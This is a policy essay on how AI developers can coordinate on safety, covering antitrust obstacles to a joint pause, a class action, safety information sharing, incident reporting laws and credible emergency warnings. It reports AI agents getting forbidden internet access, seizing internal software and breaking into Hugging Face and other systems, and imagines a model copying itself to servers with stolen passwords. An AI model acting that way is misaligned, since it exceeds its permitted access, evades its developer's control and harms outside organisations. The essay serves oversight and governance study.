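Offering publicly to slow down might not protect a developer from competition law. In 2004, the chief executive of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, described on a call with investors the terms on which his company would end a price war with its only rival. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, accused Valassis of inviting collusion, even though it did not allege that the rival had accepted. Valassis settled in 2006. A developer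 would be taking a similar risk, though for better reasons, if it publicly offered to extend a delay on the condition that two named competitors joined it.

### The same agreements in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and lists limits on technical development as an example. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. A joint pause by AI developers would also limit technical development, although it would hold back a technology that may endanger the public rather than one that protects it.

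European competition law is more open than American law to justifications for agreements between competitors. An agreement can be exempt from the ban on anticompetitive agreements if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 1999, the European Commission used an earlier version of this rule to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop making and importing their least efficient models, partly because it would benefit the environment. An agreement on a narrow safety threshold for AI models might be allowed on similar grounds.

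Sharing test methods would usually be lawful too. A 2023 EU regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25 percent, which the three leading American developers might exceed. If so, they would have to assess for themselves whether the project was lawful. A six-month pause would have to meet every condition of the general exception. The companies might struggle to show that their customers got a fair share of the benefit, since most of the people protected by a pause might never have bought an AI model.

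### Existing routes and their limits

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a law on joint research in 1984, requires courts to judge the ventures it covers under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the authorities, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, not three times as much. The Act would suit joint work on test methods. But as Felstead points out, it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a pause.

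In 2004, Congress extended some of this protection to organisations that write technical standards. It does not cover the companies that take part. The organisation must also be open and balance the interests of those affected, so a committee of three market leaders would probably not qualify.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department replies in a business review letter, often after several months. It can move faster, and in spring 2020 it promised to answer requests about the pandemic within a week. A favourable letter would largely remove the fear of prosecution, because only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act. But state attorneys general and customers could still sue, and the department could change its mind.

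The Defense Production Act offers better protection. It lets the president or his delegate bring companies together to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The attorney general first has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably work, and officials have to supervise the companies' meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate deliveries of scarce protective equipment. That agreement was meant to get more goods to people who needed them. Using the power to hold products back would be a considerable stretch, and would require an administration that wanted a pause.

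US competition law lets developers jointly ask the government to require a pause. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads could campaign together for laws that would hurt truckers, even if they wanted to weaken a competitor. Three AI companies could likewise draft a bill requiring a six-month pause and lobby for it together. They could not agree to start the pause early to pressure Congress. In 1990, the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC who had jointly refused to take on poor defendants until the city raised their fees, though they were free to lobby for the increase.

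If Congress passed such a bill, the antitrust problem would disappear, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. The clearest lawful way for American developers to pause together is therefore to ask Congress to require it.

### A waiver or a moat

Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. Altman replied that companies could start work without waiting for an exemption or legislation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

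The two companies may have disagreed less than they seemed to. Lehane was defending conversations, most of which are probably lawful already, while Amodei also wanted companies to agree to limit the rate of progress. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption, much broader than a narrow waiver, that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

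Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said on 15 September that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He accused them of seeking barriers that would keep out challengers. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but the administration's charge of "moat-digging" was much the same. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from a different standpoint in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

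The charge does not fit a joint pause very well. Like the waiting period in Amodei's plan, a pause would hurt the leaders most, so anyone trying to protect a monopoly would be unlikely to choose it. Ferguson's point about the combination is better, because companies allowed to discuss their development plans could also discuss prices, or agree on safety rules that only they could afford to follow.

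In August, Ferguson called competition among developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A pause in such a market would have to include nearly every frontier developer, but each additional participant would make it look more like a cartel.

Many antitrust lawyers also oppose an exemption, usually because they think existing law is flexible enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous expert opinions on agreements among AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most respondents rejected a formal exemption, and many wanted official guidance or prompt business review letters. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the engineers'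 case might prevent courts and agencies from weighing safety against competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, so the replies are a poor measure of opinion among lawyers. But the concern about the engineers' case is a good reason to doubt that existing law is flexible enough for a pause.

### The slowdown class action

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money. They say the companies reached this agreement largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI,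 and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs date the start of the coordination to the July statement.

The plaintiffs object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in the words of their complaint quoted by CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption, so in effect they are suing to make the companies get permission first. They also do not want AI to develop as fast as possible. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if private agreements among profit-seeking companies control its safety.

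Plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement. Four executives can praise the same essay without agreeing on when to slow down, by how much or for how long. In *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. The plaintiffs' best precedent is probably *Interstate Circuit* (1939), in which the Court inferred an agreement among film distributors who had all received the same proposal and then acted on it. AI companies did not obviously act on Amodei's proposal, since they kept releasing models rapidly through the autumn. Anthropic's delayed training run might help the plaintiffs a little, but the company can say it made that decision alone.

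By mid-November the dispute was still about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to let the company split off. That ruling does not decide whether anyone broke the law.

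Claims like these can fail early. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* describes a suit over claims that Microsoft forced OpenAI to use only its cloud computing. A federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim but declined to send the other claims to arbitration. The comparison is rough, because the slowdown case involves an alleged deal among competitors, which courts treat more severely. Even a weak suit can be costly if the companies have to hand over years of internal messages about their rivals.

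### The law or uncertainty about it

Legal uncertainty is the main obstacle to sharing test methods. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public whether to issue new ones. In *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and the US Department*, Abbott (2026), a former FTC general counsel, proposed that the agencies promise not to challenge most joint safety testing and technical standards. That promise would probably be enough for test methods and for a carefully written release threshold, since the companies would likely win in court anyway.

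The main obstacle to a joint pause is the law itself, so agency guidance would not be enough. Abbott's proposal excludes plain agreements to limit output, and no guidance can stop a customer from suing. If the waiver Amodei asked for means protection from private lawsuits, an agency cannot grant it. Only Congress can give developers that protection, unless they act under a Defense Production Act agreement.

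How much competition law deters developers from agreeing to pause depends on whether they fear damages or prison. Suppose 30 million people pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and a jury finds that a six-month pause made those subscriptions worth 5 percent less. The subscribers' loss would be $180 million, which the court would triple to $540 million. Business customers' claims could add a good deal more, but the companies would probably lose far more from the pause itself. A developer that believed its next model might cause a catastrophe should be willing to pay. The risk of prison, where the maximum sentence is ten years, might still deter its executives. Official guidance would help most with that fear, but it would have to cover pauses.

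A company that does not want to slow down can also use antitrust law as an excuse, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it would pause if it were allowed to. Developers could make the excuse less plausible by asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan, such as a pause that starts only when an independent tester finds a defined danger and ends after a fixed period. If the department refused, Congress would at least have a concrete agreement to consider.

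Felstead suggests that Congress amend the cooperative research law to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, for a fixed time and under public review. This would be safer than a broad exemption, because companies could not use it to delay products whenever they liked. But companies could still choose not to pause. A statutory duty would require them to, and would give each company some assurance that its rivals would stop too.

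## Whether developers share safety information without a duty to report

Sharing safety information should be the easiest kind of cooperation to manage without a statute, of all those AI developers have discussed. A company can warn its rivals about a dangerous flaw without delaying anything, and competition law is much less of an obstacle to a warning than to a joint pause. Six companies have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025. The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 showed what a developer discloses when no law clearly requires it to.

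### What a company gains and loses by sharing

Developers have a good reason to share safety information when the same outsider threatens all of them. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, will probably try it on several companies' models. Rivals who copy models can also threaten several developers at once. Armbruster's *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were sharing ways to detect Chinese developers training on their models' answers. If that is right, competitors can cooperate quickly against a threat to their profits. The announcement is weaker evidence that they would cooperate when the threat is mainly to other people.

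Developers also share a reputation. Cristian Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, discusses the damage that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would do to the whole industry's reputation (Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). A careful developer should therefore want careless ones to learn from its mistakes. But a shared reputation also gives developers a reason to keep quiet about their own accidents, which don't harm anyone's reputation until they become public.

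Sharing safety information carries several risks. An admission can become evidence in a lawsuit, and a description of what a new model can do tells rivals how good it is. Details that help defenders may also help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the leading American developers support, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. Mengesha adds that companies like to keep their plans vague because it helps them bargain with regulators and competitors.

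Suppose six companies each find one serious flaw a year. Telling the others costs the finder $2 million in legal work and lost secrecy, and saves each of the other five $1 million. If everyone shares, each company spends $2 million and saves $5 million. A company that keeps quiet while the others share still saves $5 million but spends nothing. The same temptation leads developers to race, but withholding information is even harder to detect because nobody else knows what a silent company has found.

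### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its information-sharing agreement, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, which the Forum published in March 2025. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer.

The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; attempts by outsiders to steal or tamper with models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Members choose what to share, but they may use what they receive only for safety and security. A company that hears about a rival's alarming new capability may use the information to write a better test for it, but not to build the same capability. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and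 legal protections with its members' lawyers. If the limits on use are enforceable, the companies are relying on a contract to protect an exchange that no law requires.

Outsiders know little about how members have used the agreement. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, says that members have exchanged security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum used some of this material to write guidance on questions that could help with biological or cyber attacks. The update doesn't give the number of reports or describe any particular case, so members may be sharing their most worrying discoveries or only the ones they lose little by sharing. Some secrecy makes sense, since people could use a published collection of jailbreaks to misuse models. But the Forum could publish the number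 of reports each member has made without revealing their contents.

Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that companies need clearer guidance on what they can share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also wanted officials to clarify when information that companies volunteer to an agency might become public. He avoided lobbying for any particular measure, but he thinks legal uncertainty hinders the voluntary system he runs for the industry.

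### Who knew about the Hugging Face intrusion

The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | Whom they told | Duty or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access | Apparently nobody outside OpenAI | No clear duty |
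| 27 June | OpenAI staff traced a security alert to a cyber evaluation and let it continue | Apparently nobody outside OpenAI | No clear duty |
| 6 July | OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of some internal software | JFrog, the software's maker, about the flaw | Choice, in line with security custom |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose | Law enforcement and the public | Apparently choice |
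| 20 July | OpenAI found signs that the agents were its own | Hugging Face, the same day | Choice |
| 21 July | Both companies knew of OpenAI's role | The public | Choice |
| 26 August | OpenAI had reconstructed most of what happened | The public, in a 37-page report | Choice, under public pressure |

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. By OpenAI's own dates, it took nine days to realise that its agents were responsible and less than a day to tell the victim, Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, makes it sound as though OpenAI withheld the news. If OpenAI's dates are accurate, a stricter reporting deadline would have changed little in July, because such deadlines usually start when the company discovers the incident.

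Hugging Face's openness also helped OpenAI find out what its agents had done. OpenAI received a separate alert on 19 July, but it made the connection by comparing its findings with what Hugging Face already knew. If Hugging Face had kept quiet to protect its reputation, the discovery might have taken longer.

### What OpenAI and its rivals left out

OpenAI's first announcement was short. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company had promised a full report without giving a date, and that Greg Brockman had dodged journalists' questions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that employees of competing developers were among the people asking questions in public. Any information companies shared through the Forum had evidently not satisfied these employees.

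OpenAI was fairly candid in the report it eventually published, which disclosed two unflattering facts, the warning signs in May and the decision in June to let the evaluation continue. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own 91-page analysis on the same day. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that they had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local says their review covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says it began on 7 July. Neither period includes May. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but has to rely on OpenAI for what its managers knew.

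Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that within weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's disclosure to 30 July and the earliest of the tests to April. OpenAI's admission may have led its rivals to check their own records, or made it less embarrassing for them to admit breaches too. These admissions are the best evidence from 2026 that openness can spread among developers without a law.

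However, outsiders cannot tell how complete these admissions were. Mission Local recounts an early September Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. OpenAI may not have known about the hijacking in August. If it did, it published a long and apparently frank report on one incident while keeping quiet about another.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

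In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's supplier urged the company to warn its other customers, but it never sent the warning. In March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made much the same mistake after a similar valve stuck, and about half the reactor core melted.

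The American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December. It collects reports of mishaps and passes the lessons on to every plant. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends around two weeks at each plant and grades it. The grades are not public, but chief executives learn one another's results at an annual meeting. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how well the embarrassment of a poor grade in front of peers worked. The title refers to the operators' belief that another accident at any plant could put them all out of business. The industry's mutual insurer also requires membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

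The institute's peer pressure had a regulator behind it. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Once the plant had stopped earning money, the institute's pressure got results. It told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the top two executives soon left.

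The law also helped keep the institute's reports confidential. The institute gave the commission copies on the understanding that they would stay private, and a campaign group sought them under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a federal appeals court let the commission withhold them, because companies might otherwise stop volunteering such information.

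AI developers have little from this system beyond the fear of a shared disaster. Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity to captive local customers, so they lost almost nothing by showing another operator their control room, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers. A mutual insurer might give developers a financial reason to share safety information. Trout favors one that would cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks, but he doubts it will appear unless the government requires developers to buy such insurance, so even this private incentive would probably need a statute.

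### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the news did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting pilots to report close calls. Many pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began to receive the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it publishes anything. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA waives any fine or suspension, as long as the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. The waiver does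 not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots, controllers and others now send in around 100,000 reports a year.

This arrangement would be hard to copy in AI. Removing the names from a report protects the people involved when it could be about any of thousands of flights, but only a handful of companies run frontier models, and people in the field would recognise an anonymous account of several hundred agents attacking a website. The aviation system also takes reports from individuals, who can describe a mistake without asking their employer's lawyers, but an engineer at an AI developer has more to fear from the company than from a regulator. SB 53 protects some employees who report risks, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a company that retaliates faces a penalty of $10,000 per violation, which is very little for a large developer.

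### A legal shield for cyber warnings

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes several deterrents to sharing information about cyberattacks but does not require companies to share it. A company that shares signs of a cyberattack under the act's rules cannot be sued for doing so, and antitrust law does not apply to such exchanges between companies. Federal agencies may not release the information they receive in response to public-records requests, and they generally cannot use it to take action against a company's lawful activities. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

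Despite these protections, the number of threat indicators shared through the Department of Homeland Security's automated system fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, according to a 2024 report by the department's inspector general. Companies also exchange warnings in private groups, which this figure leaves out, so the total may have fallen much less. Still, the drop suggests that protecting people who share information is not always enough to get them to share it.

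The legal protection is also unreliable, because Congress gave it an end date. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, during a dispute over government funding. Congress revived it in November, but only until the end of January 2026, when it needed another short extension. A company's lawyers are unlikely to approve a permanent sharing programme that relies on protection that may lapse within months.

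An AI developer could probably use the act to tell a rival about hackers trying to steal its model weights. The act would be much less useful for reporting that a model had learned to deceive its testers or had become better at designing biological viruses, since neither is a cyber threat in the ordinary sense. The Forum's agreement covers such abilities, but a private agreement cannot protect a company from customer lawsuits or court orders to hand over its messages.

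### What a developer has to report

The statutes in California, New York and the European Union differ more in their deadlines and penalties than in the kinds of event they cover. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* sets out California's deadlines. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines under it until August 2026.

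| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model of its developer | The same definition as California's | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights |
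| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; from two to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

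California officials concluded that OpenAI was not required to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger California's AI law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

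Arnold and Llerena explain why the intrusion was hard to fit into the act. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires that a model used deception to escape its developer's control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents may have met some of these conditions, but it was far from clear that they met them all. A company would often need a full investigation to find out whether an incident qualifies, but officials want reports so that they can learn what happened. Illinois has adopted the same definition, so three states now have this problem.

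The European code comes closer to covering the intrusion, because it gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. OpenAI could have replied that a prototype it never meant to release was mainly responsible. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53 in August.

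### Whether a duty makes companies more guarded

The Forum thinks a broad duty to report could leave officials with less useful information. If telling another developer about a near miss might oblige a company to tell the government, its lawyers will advise it to tell neither. Officials could also receive so many trivial reports that they miss the serious ones. The Forum would therefore limit mandatory reporting to clearly defined, serious events and leave early warnings to voluntary channels. Its members have an interest in a narrow duty because they would have to write the reports, but the aviation regulator's first attempt shows their concern is justified.

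A voluntary system is most likely to fall short on near misses, though, because nobody outside the company is hurt and able to complain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents, as safety researchers in other industries usually do. Arnold and Llerena would require a brief notice for a wide range of events and a detailed report only for the worst. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. They add that a duty to report whatever a risk assessment finds can give a company an incentive not to look for risks, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the assessment.

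Denmark combined a duty to report with protection for those who did. Before 2001, its air traffic controllers could face punishment for mistakes they reported, and they reported about 15 incidents a year. A new law made it an offence not to report an incident, but controllers who reported one could no longer be punished for most mistakes. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003), found that they sent in more than 900 reports in the first year. AI developers would probably be less forthcoming, because they compete for customers and controllers do not. But the Danish figures are strong evidence that a duty to report need not make people more guarded if reporting protects them from punishment.

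A company may ignore a duty to report if reporting could expose it to punishment. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. State laws required Uber to notify the people affected, but it paid the hackers $100,000 and did not disclose the breach for a year. Uber was already under federal investigation for an earlier breach, which gave it another reason to hide the new one. It later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing the federal investigation.

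For OpenAI, a duty to report near misses would have mattered most in May. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to what its staff saw on 26 May, the company would have owed the state a report by 10 June, a month before the break-in. The report's writers might have asked why agents were exchanging messages. OpenAI's later inquiry found that agents had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, though the company believes that activity was unrelated. The report might equally have been a few bland lines, since the managers responsible for incident response still did not understand in early July what the messages meant.

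Someone would also have had to act on the report. LawAI finds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The act exempts incident reports from California's public-records law (Counsel Stack's copy), which should make companies less afraid to submit them. It allows officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not list rival developers or companies in danger. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out the act, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) want California to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, but Hugging Face would also have needed someone to pass the warning on.

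## Whether warnings and emergency contacts work without a treaty

If a model is already running uncontrolled on the internet, the people it threatens may have only hours to react, and they may have to decide whether to believe a warning from a competitor or a foreign government. Game theorists have worked out when a rival's warning should be believed. Governments also have more than sixty years of experience with emergency contacts, under arrangements whose legal force varies widely.

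### What makes a warning believable

Suppose developer A discovers on a Friday night that one of its models has copied itself to rented servers and is using stolen passwords to enter other companies' systems. A calls developer B and asks B to suspend a training run while B checks its own data centres. B hesitates because, if A is exaggerating, B will fall behind its competitors for no good reason.

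A warning is easier to believe when both sides want to avoid the same disaster. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he fears the other is about to. Reassurance could save them both, but it is hard to trust because a man who planned to shoot would offer it too.

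Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) calculates how much one person, A, can credibly tell another, B, when lying carries no penalty and their interests only partly agree. In its main example, the true state of affairs, here the size of the danger, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. B wants to match its reaction to the danger exactly, while A wants a reaction larger than that by an amount b. If b is zero, A can report the exact figure and B can believe it. If b is 0.1, A can credibly tell B at most whether the danger is above or below 0.3. B then reacts at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.65 if the danger is above 0.3 and 0.15 if it is below. When the danger is exactly 0.3, A wants a reaction of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Above 0.3 A prefers the larger reaction and below it the smaller one, so A gains nothing by lying.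 If B trusted more precise reports, A would be tempted to exaggerate. If b is 0.25 or more, B should ignore whatever A says.

When developer A warns developer B of a danger, A's incentive to exaggerate depends on what it asks B to do. A gains little if B overreacts to a request to change its passwords. But if B stops training at A's request, A gains time against a competitor, so B should want more evidence than A's own claim.

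A can make its warning more credible by doing something that a developer sending a false warning would be reluctant to do. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for governments to do this. A leader can sink costs, by accepting a loss immediately, or tie his hands, by arranging to suffer a loss later if he fails to follow through. A could sink costs by shutting down its own service before it called, or tie its hands by publicly promising to give its logs to an outside evaluator within a week. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely because a leader who has committed himself in public cannot easily back down. A developer that has publicly announced an emergency may similarly be slow to admit that it was a false alarm.

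A record of honesty also makes a warning more credible. Suppose B thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a real emergency at A on any weekend, and that A would certainly call if there were one. If A raises false alarms on 1 percent of quiet weekends, B should be 84 percent sure after a call that the emergency is real. If A raises them on 20 percent of quiet weekends, B should be only 21 percent sure. Companies that expect to deal with one another again have a reason to protect their record, but they can build one only if others can later find out whether their warnings were true.

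### The hotline and the warships

| Agreement | What the parties agreed | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline memorandum, June 1963 | A direct telegraph link for emergencies, with prompt delivery of messages to each head of government | Binding; the United States published it in its treaty series, though the Senate never voted on it |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, May 1972 | No simulated attacks on the other side's ships, clear signals, advance notice of dangerous exercises and a yearly meeting | Binding on the United States and the Soviet Union, also without a Senate vote |
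| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, April 2014 | Safe distances, standard radio phrases and no aiming of weapons at other ships | Expressly voluntary; 21 navies adopted it, including the American and Chinese ones |

During the Cuban missile crisis, an important letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach President Kennedy. The hotline was meant to prevent such delays. It carried text because officials thought leaders might misunderstand each other in conversation. The memorandum obliged both governments to set up the link and deliver messages, but neither had to send a message or answer one.

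Washington and Moscow used their hotline in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to help the ship. Soviet vessels were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow could compare the message with what the aircraft did. A hotline exchange in December 1979 went much worse. President Carter protested about the invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Soviet troops had just killed the head of that government. The prompt delivery of Brezhnev's message gave Carter no reason to believe it.

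Before the Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet crews deliberately steered dangerously close to each other's ships and sometimes collided. American officials counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year after the agreement. The agreement had no inspectors or penalties. Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), gave much of the credit to annual, unpublicized meetings where naval officers went through each side's complaints. Each navy could also retaliate in kind. But the agreement covered the high seas, and in February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

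The record of the 2014 code is mixed. Chinese and American crews often use its phrases on the radio, but in September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. The two countries also have separate, non-binding rules for aircraft, but in 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

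The binding agreement seems to have worked better than the voluntary code, but its legal status may not be the reason. The Soviet navy wanted to sail the oceans as freely as the American one, so both gained from orderly encounters. China objects to American warships being near its coast at all, and a close pass is one way to object. The Chinese destroyer's manoeuvre in 2018 probably also broke the international rules on preventing collisions, which bind both countries. A binding code would have strengthened Washington's complaint without reducing Beijing's motive to ignore the code.

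### A call that China declined

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, although the two ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

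Formal agreements have not kept Chinese officials talking either. The US and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. According to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, these meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024. Since then the militaries have met twice a year, most recently in Shanghai in November 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their working group on crisis communication met in Washington the same month.

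A government that regards contact as a favour can withdraw it as punishment, and is most likely to do so when relations are worst and the other side most needs an answer. Some Chinese strategists also fear that dependable emergency contacts would make American forces bolder. Similarly, an AI developer that knows it can always call and explain may take more risks with its agents.

### The American-Chinese AI channel

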